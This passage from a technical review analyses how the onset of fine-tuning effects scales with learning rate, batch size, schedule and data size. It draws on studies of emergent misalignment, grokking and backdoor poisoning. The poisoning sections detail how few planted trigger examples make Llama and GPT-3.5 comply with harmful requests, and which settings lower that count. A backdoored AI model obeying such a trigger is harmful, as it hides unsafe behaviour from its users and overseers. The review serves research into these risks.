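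Most fine-tuning of language models instead uses Adam or a variant of it. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient is clear, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, so each weight moves by about η per step and T·η is again constant at onset. If the gradient is noisy, the denominator is roughly σ/√B and the useful movement per step is η√B·μ/σ, so T·η·√B is constant. Quadrupling the batch size then doubles the useful movement per step. In random drift under Adam, each weight jitters by about η per step at any batch size, so T·η² is constant.

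The remaining two accounts do not involve weight movement. Onset could come after a fixed number of examples if reorganization requires enough distinct evidence and the learning rate hardly affects how much the model learns from each example. Onset after a fixed number of steps is harder to justify, unless part of the set-up depends on the step count, such as a warm-up that ends at step 50.

All of these accounts have the form T = k·η^a·B^b, where k depends on the model and task. The table gives the exponents a and b.

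| Account | Constant at onset | Exponent of η (a) | Exponent of B (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | T | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed examples | T·B | 0 | −1 |
| Steady drift (SGD, or Adam with clear gradients) | T·η | −1 | 0 |
| Random drift, SGD | T·η²/B | −2 | 1 |
| Adam with noisy gradients | T·η·√B | −1 | −1/2 |
| Random drift, Adam | T·η² | −2 | 0 |

Practitioners rarely change the batch size alone. When they multiply it by some factor, they commonly multiply the learning rate by the same factor for SGD (the linear scaling rule) or by the square root of that factor for Adam (the square-root rule). If η is proportional to B, T·η and T·η²/B are both proportional to T·B, the number of examples processed, so an SGD run makes the same progress per example at any batch size. If η is proportional to √B, the same holds for both noisy Adam and random drift under Adam.

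This makes the rules useful for training, but it also complicates the study of thresholds. The next table gives the predicted onset step after four changes to the earlier example run (onset at step 50, batch size 32, learning rate 0.0001).

| Account | Rate halved | Batch ×4 | Batch ×4, rate ×4 (linear rule) | Batch ×4, rate ×2 (square-root rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
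| Fixed examples | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Steady drift | 100 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Random drift, SGD | 200 | 200 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Adam with noisy gradients | 100 | 25 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Random drift, Adam | 200 | 50 | 3.1 | 12.5 |

When SGD training follows the linear scaling rule, onset comes after a fixed number of examples whether steady drift, random drift or the examples themselves cause it. Adam with the square-root rule has the same problem. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary the learning rate at a fixed batch size and the batch size at a fixed learning rate, rather than scaling the two together.

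### Schedules and summed learning rate

When the learning rate changes during a run, the sum of the rates so far replaces T·η. Under the steady-drift account, onset occurs at the step where this sum reaches a fixed value S. For noisy Adam, the sum is multiplied by √B, and for random drift, the squared rates are summed instead.

Warm-up distorts thresholds more than its length suggests. If the learning rate rises linearly to a peak η over W steps, the summed learning rate at step T is about η·T²/(2W) during warm-up and η·(T − W/2) afterwards. Warm-up therefore delays a later onset by W/2 steps, which explains the 25-step delay in the earlier example. If the onset occurs during warm-up, when the sum reaches S, it comes at T = √(2W·S/η), so halving the peak rate multiplies the onset step by only about 1.4.

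Suppose S is 0.001. Without warm-up, runs with learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0004 reach it at steps 10, 5 and 2.5. With a 50-step warm-up, they reach it at about steps 32, 22 and 16. The warm-up shrinks a fourfold difference in onset to a twofold one, which is no larger than the difference between two seeds of Qwen3-235B. A researcher who gave every run the same warm-up could easily conclude that learning rate hardly matters and that onset comes at a fixed step.

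Learning rate decay makes early steps count for more than late ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, allowed for this when they changed schedules. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice with LoRA and added a penalty on the internal features that drive emergent misalignment. With 5,900 examples and a batch size of 64, an epoch took about 92 steps. Their one-epoch runs started at a learning rate of 0.000075 and decayed linearly to zero. For longer runs they used a constant 0.0000375 to keep the total size of the first epoch's updates roughly comparable. Under both schedules, the learning rates sum to about 0.00345 over that epoch.

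The two schedules have the same summed learning rate only at the end of the epoch. Halfway through, the sum is 0.0026 for the decaying schedule and 0.0017 for the constant one. If onset depends on this sum, an onset at step 46 of the constant run would come at step 27 of the decaying run. Even at the end, the sum of the squared rates is a third larger for the decaying schedule. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test whether the two schedules have the same effect, and say that none of their conclusions depend on it.

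In the longer runs, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty, and one model was misaligned on about 32% of the test prompts after two epochs. Because the learning rate and batch size were constant, steps, examples and summed learning rate would describe the timing of this return equally well.

### Reconstructing Wang and colleagues' training runs

Wang and colleagues describe their settings in enough detail to estimate how much training each task received. Step counts for two of the tasks were given earlier, and the table adds most of the others, with the same 50-step warm-up. The last two columns give the summed learning rate under two assumptions about the learning rate after warm-up.

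| Task | Steps | Share in warm-up | LoRA rate (rank 32) | Full fine-tuning rate | Ratio | LoRA sum, constant rate | LoRA sum, linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 250 | 20% | 0.0003 | 0.000008 | 37.5 | 0.068 | 0.038 |
| Up to 200 | 500 | 10% | 0.0003 | 0.000006 | 50 | 0.143 | 0.075 |
| Up to 400 | 500 | 10% | 0.0002 | 0.000005 | 40 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
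| Up to 500 | 500 | 10% | 0.0003 | 0.000004 | 75 | 0.143 | 0.075 |
| Multiplication and division | 100 | 50% | 0.0003 | 0.000004 | 75 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Number sequences | 500 | 10% | 0.0003 | 0.000008 | 37.5 | 0.143 | 0.075 |
| Least common multiple | 125 | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.000004 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Linear functions | 250 | 20% | 0.0003 | 0.000008 | 37.5 | 0.068 | 0.038 |

The step counts are correct only if the stated dataset sizes include the 20% held out for testing. If the sizes cover only the training examples, every run was a quarter longer than calculated. The warm-up shares are correct only if the 50 warm-up steps are weight updates. Each update pooled four batches of 8, so if the 50 steps were individual batches, warm-up lasted only about 12 updates. Wang and colleagues do not state the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule after warm-up, the LoRA scaling factor, the spacing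 of their checkpoints, or the learning rate for full fine-tuning on addition and subtraction up to 300.

Even with these gaps, the number-sequence runs clearly received much more training than the least-common-multiple runs, with about six or seven times the summed learning rate under either schedule. A difference between the two tasks' circuits after training could therefore come from the task or from the amount of training.

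The missing learning-rate schedule matters for their main result that circuit changes shrink as accuracy improves. Suppose they saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints in the 250-step run on sums up to 100. If the learning rate decayed linearly to zero after warm-up, as it does by default in some widely used training software, then the learning rate summed over the steps between the last two checkpoints was a fifteenth of the sum for the interval just after warm-up. The circuit would have changed less and less simply because the weights were hardly moving. If the rate stayed constant, the shrinking changes are much better evidence that the circuit had settled.

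However, the most edges changed in the first interval of the run, even though its summed learning rate was only a quarter of that of a later interval, given equal spacing and a constant rate after warm-up. Circuit change was therefore not proportional to summed learning rate. Steep gradients at the start of training would explain this, as would edges near the 5% cut that crossed it after a tiny change in the weights.

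Summed learning rate does not work for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. On sums up to 100, both methods ended at about 97% accuracy with similar circuit changes, but full fine-tuning had a summed rate of about 0.0018, if the rate stayed constant after warm-up, and LoRA had 0.068.

### A tenfold difference in learning rate

Jain and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that vary the learning rate and then examine the model's internals. They fine-tuned small transformers for 10,000 steps to count the letter b, with a learning rate of either a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining average.

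The experiments also varied the pretraining and fine-tuning data. In pretraining, 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting problems asked the model to count b, and most or many of the others asked it to count a. In fine-tuning, the share of examples with a shortcut ranged from 0% to 100%. In those examples, b always appeared exactly once more than a, so a model could solve them by counting a, as in pretraining, and adding one.

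When the model had counted b in 10% or 30% of the problems, it generally learned the new task properly, even if most of the fine-tuning examples contained the shortcut. When b had been rare, the model learned the task properly only at the higher learning rate and only if some examples lacked the shortcut. Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. In most settings, the probes could still recover the count of a after fine-tuning. Their accuracy dropped only at the higher learning rate in models that had rarely counted b. At the lower rate, the old ability survived under the thin wrapper described earlier.

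All these runs had the same number of steps, so step count alone cannot explain the difference, but steady drift in proportion to the summed learning rate can. That sum was equivalent to 1,000 steps at the pretraining rate for the high-rate runs and 100 for the low-rate runs. If drift is the explanation, the low-rate model at step 10,000 should resemble the high-rate model at step 1,000, and would need about 100,000 steps to change as much as the high-rate model did by the end. Jain and colleagues did not extend the low-rate runs that far, so the lower rate may have prevented the change or only delayed it. A rule based on summed learning rate transfers only if the change was delayed.

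They also measured how fast a lost ability returned when they fine-tuned the models back to counting a. Models that had practised counting b often in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, even at a low learning rate. Those that had rarely practised it needed about 3,000. A comparison model, pretrained to count b and then trained to count a, took 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher rate. The fast recoveries are good evidence that the old mechanism had survived. Recovery in 3,000 steps is weaker evidence, because it took only a third fewer steps than the comparison model needed. The number of steps to a change can therefore differ up to thirtyfold depending on what the model practised in pretraining.

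The same pattern appeared in small language models trained on children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned these models on stories without plot twists so that they would stop writing them, then trained them to write twists again. In one model fine-tuned at the higher learning rate, the share of stories with twists rose from 44% to 81% after 30 steps of retraining. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining went from 12% to 31% in 30 steps and needed 3,000 to reach 81%. Fine-tuning at the lower rate had left twists in 69% of stories before retraining, which fits the idea that the weights had moved less. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, and small differences between them mean little.

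### Weight distance and training loss as progress variables

A researcher can measure the distance from the pretrained weights directly instead of estimating it from the learning rates. This measurement includes the effects of the optimizer and the schedule. It also puts LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same scale if the researcher computes the change that the LoRA matrices make to the full weights.

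Weight distance counts all movement equally, including noise. Suppose a model has a million weights, and each wanders randomly by 0.001 during an SGD run. Together they move a distance of √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1. If the change that reorganizes the circuit has a size of 0.1, it raises the total distance only to 1.005. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise and lowers the total to 0.51, with the same useful change. Two runs could therefore reorganize at the same point but differ almost twofold in weight distance.

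Weight changes of equal distance can also affect a circuit differently. A rank-32 LoRA update changes each weight matrix in at most 32 directions, while full fine-tuning can spread a change of the same size over thousands. The concentrated change may affect the circuit more strongly, so a distance threshold from one method needs checking before it is used for the other.

Training loss measures how much the model has learned from the data rather than how far its weights have moved. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined whether training loss predicts emergent misalignment, which is a measure of behaviour, not circuits. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on narrow datasets such as bad medical advice and insecure code. In most cases, misalignment increased as training loss fell, roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss.

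Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule for one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and one dataset of risky financial advice, in runs of about 300 steps. Some schedules followed a cosine curve down to zero, with or without restarts, after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps. Others raised and lowered the rate in repeated cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss but better alignment, which would suggest that its schedule had led to a safer solution. The largest such alignment gap was 1.5 points on a 100-point scale for 320 harmful questions, and 4.1 points for 200 general questions. It reached 16 points on a set of only 24 questions, probably because of noise.

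The correlation between training loss and the alignment or harmlessness score ranged from 0.26 to 0.84 across question sets. It tended to be higher with more questions, as expected if noise in the scores weakened the measured correlation. For alignment on harmful questions, it rose from 0.44 with 24 questions to 0.84 with all 320.

The schedule made little difference once loss was taken into account, but the learning rate summed over steps predicts the same result. A linear warm-up from zero and a cosine decay to zero each average half the peak rate, so a 300-step run that combines them has a summed rate of about 150 times the peak, whether warm-up lasts 5 steps or 80. Restarts do not change this if each cycle also falls to zero. The cosine runs with the same peak rate therefore had almost the same summed learning rate, and their loss curves eventually converged. Separating loss from summed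 learning rate would require runs that reach the same loss with different sums.

The comparison also covers finished runs, most of them already badly misaligned, with an average alignment score of about 18 out of 100 on the harmful questions. It supports the claim that loss tracks how far misalignment has gone, but gives little information about when misalignment began.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu give a counterexample to using training loss as a general measure of progress. In one version of their method, they also froze the layers after the one with the penalty. Misalignment then fell from 38% to 3%, and training loss on the financial advice was no worse. Two models can therefore fit the data equally well and behave very differently. Their method changes the training objective, so loss might still be a good guide among runs with the same objective.

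Loss is also not comparable across datasets, since a loss of 1.0 may be excellent on varied prose and poor on arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues trained Phi-4, a smaller model, on risky financial advice, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so it could not be used to date later changes. And because a reorganized circuit may lower the loss, a rule such as "onset comes at a loss of 0.8" may partly describe the change it is supposed to predict. A developer can use such a rule to monitor a run, but cannot work out the onset step in advance without knowing how fast the loss will fall.

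### Where summed learning rate fails

The steady-drift rule requires small steps, and how small depends on the curvature of the loss. For a single weight x with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature, each SGD step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηh|. At ηh = 0.01, 100 steps leave 37% of the original distance, and at ηh = 0.1, 10 steps leave 35%. The results are close, and ηh summed over the steps is 1 in both cases. Two steps at ηh = 0.5 have the same sum but leave only 25%, and one step at ηh = 1 lands exactly on the minimum. Above ηh = 2, training is unstable because each step overshoots so far that the distance grows. At ηh = 2.5, four steps leave the weight five times as far from the minimum as it started.

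A network's loss curves differently in different directions, so a learning rate can be stable in most directions and unstable in a few. If reorganization starts earlier at a higher rate, training may be moving faster along the same path or may have jumped to a different one. Either explanation could apply to the high-rate models of Jain and colleagues.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, changes the exponents. When noise dominates, a batch gradient's length is roughly proportional to 1/√B, so clipping shortens the gradients from smaller batches more. If clipping affects every step, SGD's useful movement per step becomes proportional to η√B, as it is for noisy Adam. With Adam, shortening every gradient by the same factor has almost no effect, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the update. Clipping matters with Adam mainly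 when it affects some steps much more than others.

With its usual settings, Adam also averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps, which is long compared with many fine-tuning runs and longer than any run in the reconstruction above. If the gradient is ten times larger in the first 10 steps than in the next 90, the average at step 100 is still about 11 times the current squared gradient. Each step then moves the weights about 3.3 times less than it would if the average matched the current value, so the summed learning rate overstates how much training happened late in the run.

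LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two small matrices, scaled by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant that the researcher chooses. One of the small matrices starts at zero and the other starts with random values. Under Adam, the change at first grows in proportion to α times the summed learning rate, so doubling α has about the same initial effect as doubling the learning rate. The rank largely cancels because a higher rank adds more terms to the product while 1/r shrinks each of them. This is consistent with the argument by Thinking Machines that the best learning rate hardly depends on rank.

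Later, once the random matrix has also moved appreciably, both factors grow together and the change becomes roughly proportional to the square of the summed learning rate. Two LoRA runs with the same α should still reach the same point at the same summed rate if the gradients are clear and the steps small. A LoRA run with a different α, or a full fine-tuning run, will reach a different point. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report an α of 32 at rank 16, so other researchers could convert their summed rate to a different α. The sums reconstructed for Wang and colleagues' LoRA runs cannot be converted because their α is unknown.

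## Testing whether a data-size threshold survives a change of settings

A threshold stated as a number of training examples is the most convenient kind, because a developer can count examples before a run begins. But experiments that vary only dataset size don't show whether the number holds at another learning rate, batch size or schedule. Published claims of a critical number differ widely in what the researchers varied. One concerns examples planted to teach a model a conditional behaviour, another concerns the point at which more fine-tuning data makes factual answers worse, and a third comes from a theory of when networks stop memorizing.

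### Planted examples in a growing dataset

In data poisoning, someone plants examples in a model's training data to teach it a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, the trigger. Earlier studies usually stated the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the absolute number of poisoned examples matters instead, measuring the models' behaviour but not their circuits.

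In their main fine-tuning experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Each run lasted one epoch, with a batch size of 32 and a constant learning rate of 0.00005. They repeated each setting five times and took the median success rate, which is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model complied. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples needed.

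The smaller runs had about 31 steps and the larger ones about 3,125, so total steps and total summed learning rate both grew a hundredfold. Neither total can determine success, which depends on how far the planted examples themselves move the weights. Each update averages the gradients of 32 examples, so a planted example contributes a 32nd of one update however long the run is. If the clean examples neither help nor hinder, SGD moves the weights towards the new behaviour in proportion to N·η/B, where N is the number of planted examples, η the learning rate and B the batch size. This doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The account therefore predicts that the number of planted examples needed should rise when a developer lowers the learning rate or enlarges the batch, even if it stays constant as clean data is added.

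Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Llama results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of planted examples. According to this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number grows very slowly, roughly as log log n. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. The formula also has no term for the learning rate or the batch size, so it describes only runs with the settings they used.

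The same pattern appeared in two other set-ups. In the first, the researchers used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a batch size of 1, to switch from English to German after the trigger. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the second, they pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Model size and data grew together in that comparison, but halving and doubling the data for the two smallest models gave similar results.

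### What does move the number

The learning rate had a much larger effect than dataset size. OpenAI's service lets users set a multiplier on the learning rate, and Souly and colleagues varied it from 1 to 16 on datasets of 1,000 examples. The number of planted examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 at a multiplier of 1 to 20 at a multiplier of 16. Their comparison of dataset sizes used a multiplier of 2 and found that 50 to 90 planted examples were needed. A developer who took that range as a safe limit and then trained at a multiplier of 16 would overestimate the limit by a factor of at least two.

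If N·η were constant, a sixteenfold cut in the learning rate would raise the required number of examples from 20 to 320. If only the number of examples mattered, the requirement would stay at 20. The observed requirement is 90, close to the 80 expected if it scaled with the inverse square root of the rate. The experiment tested counts in steps of ten, so the true increase could be anywhere from fourfold to ninefold. At the highest rates, each training step may be so large that part of the extra movement is wasted, though the experiment cannot confirm this. In the Llama runs, too, lower constant rates required more planted examples.

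Replacing the constant learning rate with a linear decay made little difference as long as the planted examples were spread evenly through the run. This is unsurprising, because evenly spread examples are trained at half the starting rate on average, and under inverse-square-root scaling that raises the number needed by only a factor of 1.4. Putting all the planted examples at the end of a decaying run worked much less well. If the rate falls to zero over 10,000 examples and the planted ones lie within the last 200, their average learning rate is 1% of the starting value.

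Position mattered even at a constant learning rate. Souly and colleagues report that 20 planted examples were enough to teach the behaviour at the start of fine-tuning, but about 100 were needed at the end. Early placement was still mostly ineffective overall, because the clean training that followed removed the behaviour. Each planted example came with a matching refusal, so 20 placed together fill 40 places, little more than one batch. A minimum number of updates cannot explain the difference between start and end, since both placements supplied the same number. They suspect that the clean examples shifted the weights to a point from which the behaviour was harder to learn. Their results support this, since fewer planted examples were needed at the end of a run of 1,000 clean examples than at the end of a run of 10,000. If they used Adam, another possible explanation is that its running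 averages start at zero, so the first few updates move each weight by nearly the full learning rate.

Souly and colleagues separated the number of examples from the number of updates in a pretraining experiment. They resumed pretraining the open model Pythia-6.9B from its halfway point, with batches of 1,024. They varied how often a batch contained planted examples (every step, every second step or every fifth) and the share of planted examples in those batches (10%, 25% or 50%). The frequency of planted batches hardly affected the number of examples needed, but denser batches required more examples and slightly fewer steps. The researchers suggest that the model needs a minimum number of sequential updates on the behaviour. At a density of 10%, 1,000 planted examples are spread over about ten updates, compared with about two at 50%.

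In the extreme case, every example in the batch was planted. Three checkpoints, taken from a quarter of the way through pretraining to almost the end, all showed the behaviour strongly after four such batches, which is only four updates but 4,096 examples. They needed roughly as many batches when each kept its original learning rate instead of sharing the lowest one, so the learning rate seems to matter less here than in the fine-tuning runs.

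When planted examples are rare, nearly every one arrives in its own batch, so the number of examples nearly equals the number of updates that contain one. With 50 planted examples in a dataset of 100,000 and a batch size of 32, almost all 50 land in separate batches. In a dataset of 1,000, about 25 of the 31 batches would contain at least one. A threshold of 50 examples is therefore nearly the same as a threshold of 50 updates in the larger dataset. Distinguishing the two in fine-tuning would require changing the batch size, which the Llama experiments held at 32.

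### A peak at 240 examples

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a different kind of threshold in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They fine-tuned five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory. The training questions covered ten topics about places, and the test questions covered those ten and 14 others. They sorted the questions into five groups by how often the pretrained model already got them right, and trained on one group at a time. They report that accuracy improved as the number of training examples rose from 60 to 240 and then usually declined, whichever group they used.

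Every run used a batch size of 8, one epoch, the AdamW optimizer (Adam with weight decay) and a cosine schedule with a learning rate of 0.00001, so the number of examples determined how much training the model received. A run on 240 examples had 30 steps and, if the rate decayed to zero, a summed learning rate of about 0.00015. A run on 1,920 examples had 240 steps and a sum of about 0.0012. The peak at 240 examples could therefore depend on the number of examples, the number of steps or the summed learning rate. If it depends on the summed rate, doubling the learning rate would move the peak to 120 examples, and doubling the batch size would move it to 480.

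The decline also depends on the data. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B, in percent, after training on each group.

| How often the pretrained model was right on the training questions | Same topics, 240 examples | Same topics, 1,920 examples | New topics, 240 examples | New topics, 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 52.4 | 49.4 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
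| 25 to 50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 54.0 |
| 50 to 75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| More than 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 51.7 |

Only questions the model rarely or never got right produced a large drop in accuracy, mainly on the topics it had trained on. In the two middle groups the drop was 0.5 to 1.4 points, about the same as the variation between repeated runs. For the questions the model knew best, accuracy was slightly higher with 1,920 examples than with 240. The abstract reports a fall of up to 14%, but that figure compares 1,920 unknown questions with 240 from the middle group, so part of the fall comes from the kind of data rather than the amount. Among unknown questions alone, accuracy fell by 9 to 10 points.

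Ye and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that accuracy peaks at different data sizes depending on the base model and hyperparameters. They claim only that accuracy declines beyond some point. That is much weaker than claiming a threshold of 240, and it fits the evidence better.

Another of their experiments suggests that excess weight movement causes the decline. They ranked each fine-tuned model's weights by how much they had changed relative to their original size, then reset the most changed ones to their pretrained values. Resetting 20% of the weights improved accuracy on the same topics for every Llama-3-8B model trained on 1,920 examples. For the model trained on unknown questions, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 54.8%. With the best reset for each model, the one trained on 1,920 examples from the middle group reached 62.2%, and the one trained on 240 examples from that group reached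 60.4%.

The model had apparently learned something useful from the larger dataset, but the extra weight changes had masked it. If so, the peak at 240 partly reflects how far these settings moved the weights. The evidence is not conclusive, because choosing the best share of weights to reset by test accuracy inflates the result. The ranking also gives a higher place to weights that started near zero, since even a tiny change is large relative to them.

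A peak also differs from an onset. It marks the point where losses begin to outweigh gains, so a setting that speeds up either one can move it. For example, training may quickly teach a model the expected answer format and more slowly damage what it knows. The peak would then depend on both rates, and neither process would have to start abruptly.

### A critical size derived from theory

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) derived a threshold from a theory of grokking, the delayed generalization described earlier. The theory let them predict how sensitive the threshold would be to settings. They use "circuit" loosely to mean any internal mechanism that turns inputs into answers. They assume that a network can fit its training data with either a circuit that memorizes the examples or one that applies a general rule.

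Their training objective has two parts:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

The second term is weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights θ, with strength α. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which generally takes larger weights. Weight decay counteracts this growth. A circuit that reaches a given confidence with smaller weights is more efficient, and it should be stronger than less efficient circuits at the end of training.

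The circuit for the general rule already covers a new training example, so its weights need not change. The memorizing circuit has to store the example, which takes extra weight. With a handful of examples, the memorizing circuit needs less weight than the general one, but the amount it needs grows with the dataset. The critical dataset size is where the two circuits need the same amount of weight.

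An invented example shows why the strength of weight decay, α, should not change the critical size. Suppose the generalizing circuit has a squared weight norm of 1,000, and the memorizing circuit needs one unit per example to reach the same confidence. Their squared norms are equal at 1,000 examples. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the penalties are still equal at 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues predict that the critical size is the same at any nonzero weight decay. The learning rate and batch size do not appear in the loss, so by the same reasoning they should not change the critical size either, provided that training runs to the end and finds the same circuits.

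Varma and colleagues tested the weight-decay prediction on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained a network on all 12,769 possible problems until it learned the general rule, then continued training on a smaller subset and measured accuracy on the problems left out. With a large enough subset, the network kept its accuracy. Below a certain size, accuracy collapsed to nearly zero because the network had gone back to memorizing. The accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. On other modular arithmetic and symmetric-group tasks, the transition also came at the same size across weight-decay strengths for most datasets.

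They also tested the argument about weight size. They trained networks on random answers, so that the networks could only memorize, and found that larger datasets required larger weights for the same confidence. Networks that used the general rule showed no such increase. The theory had predicted this difference as well as the curves, which makes the result more convincing than the agreement of the curves alone.

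The critical size depended on where training began. Networks trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the general rule ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept, since the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. This is a serious limitation for fine-tuning, where each pretrained model is a different starting point.

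They also point out that grokking sometimes occurs without any weight decay, so their explanation is incomplete. It also assumes two clearly separate kinds of circuit. A language model has many circuits that contribute to its predictions, with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, so the sharp transition may not occur there.

### Whether a change happens and when

The theory gives a dataset size at which the model ends up using the general rule if training continues long enough. It does not give the step at which this happens, and Varma and colleagues note that weight decay may still affect the time to grokking. Changing a setting can therefore shift that step without changing the critical size, and the theory sets no limit on the size of that shift.

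Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, give a rough formula for the timing. Once a network has memorized its training data, the prediction loss is close to zero and weight decay does most of the remaining work. The weight norm then shrinks exponentially from its value w₀, and generalization comes when it reaches some lower value w*:

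t ≈ ln(w₀/w*) / γ

Here γ is the fraction by which the weights decay at each step. With AdamW, this is the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient, so halving either one doubles the number of steps to onset. At a fixed coefficient, onset comes when the learning rate summed over steps reaches a fixed value, as in the steady-drift account, even though the critical dataset size has not changed.

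Weight decay can do little in a typical fine-tuning run. Varma and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight-decay coefficient of 1, which would halve the weights in about 700 steps if nothing opposed it. At the peak learning rate of Ye and colleagues, 0.00001, and a common default coefficient of 0.01, halving them would take about 7 million steps. Their longest run on 1,920 examples lasted 240 steps. A model fine-tuned on a dataset well above the critical size could therefore keep its memorizing circuit because the run ended too soon. Other pressures towards small weights might act faster, but a developer could not assume that a threshold for fully trained networks applies to a run of a few hundred steps.

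Near the critical size, even very long runs may not show where test accuracy will end up. Varma and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, starting from random weights. At least six of the 200 runs ended with intermediate test accuracy, and many others stayed at that level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One run on 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. A researcher who stopped it at 15 million epochs would have concluded that it had settled on a mixture of the two circuits. Runs that started from a network that had already learned the rule reached their final values much faster, so the main test used that approach.

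The same ambiguity affects the count of planted examples. At a low learning rate, 20 were too few for the model to learn the behaviour in one epoch. The experiment does not show whether a second pass over the same examples would have been enough, or whether 20 are too few however long the model trains.

The critical size may also be less distinct for language than for arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers from scratch to classify reviews as positive or negative, after multiplying their initial weights by ten to delay generalization. They define the critical size as the smallest dataset with which a model reaches a chosen test accuracy, whereas Varma and colleagues define it as the size at which two circuits are equally efficient. On modular addition, the transition was sharp. Networks trained on 1,000 or 1,500 examples stayed below 50% accuracy. Near the critical size,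 generalization took about 3,500 steps, and with much more data it took about 500.

On film reviews, accuracy instead rose gradually from about 67% to 80% as the dataset grew. The critical size therefore depends on the chosen target accuracy, just as onset does under a fixed cutoff. On a larger collection of business reviews, removing 90% of the training data lowered accuracy by only about five points. Both review experiments used a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01, so they do not show whether the gradual transition would stay the same with a different coefficient. The critical size on film reviews also grew with model size, so a value measured on one model would be too low for a larger one.

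## Comparing onset across model families and sizes

A threshold found in one model helps developers of another only if both models change at about the same point. Wang and colleagues compared circuit change rates in three arithmetic models but did not determine when the change began in any of them, so the best evidence is about behaviour rather than circuits. Schreiber and Goldstein made the widest comparison, looking for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and 12 open models.

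### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

The open models belong to four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS) and have 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each went through the 43-step fine-tuning run on code examples that was described earlier, using LoRA with rank 32 and α 64. Any fine-tuning can damage a model's alignment a little, so Schreiber and Goldstein used a copy trained on secure code as the baseline for the copy trained on insecure code. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each copy's 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

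The alignment gap is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. A run counts as misaligned if this gap is statistically significant. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this criterion under both seeds. Seven models never met it, but one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, has a result for only one seed.

The table lists the seven misaligned runs. Multiplying the last safe step by the batch size of 128 gives the number of examples the model had been trained on by then. "Code task learned" is how far the model had moved towards its final tendency to write insecure code. The final column gives the last safe step as measured instead by TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

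| Model | Parameters | Seed | Final gap | Last safe step | Examples | Code task learned | Last safe step, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% | No significant loss |
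| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% | 36 |
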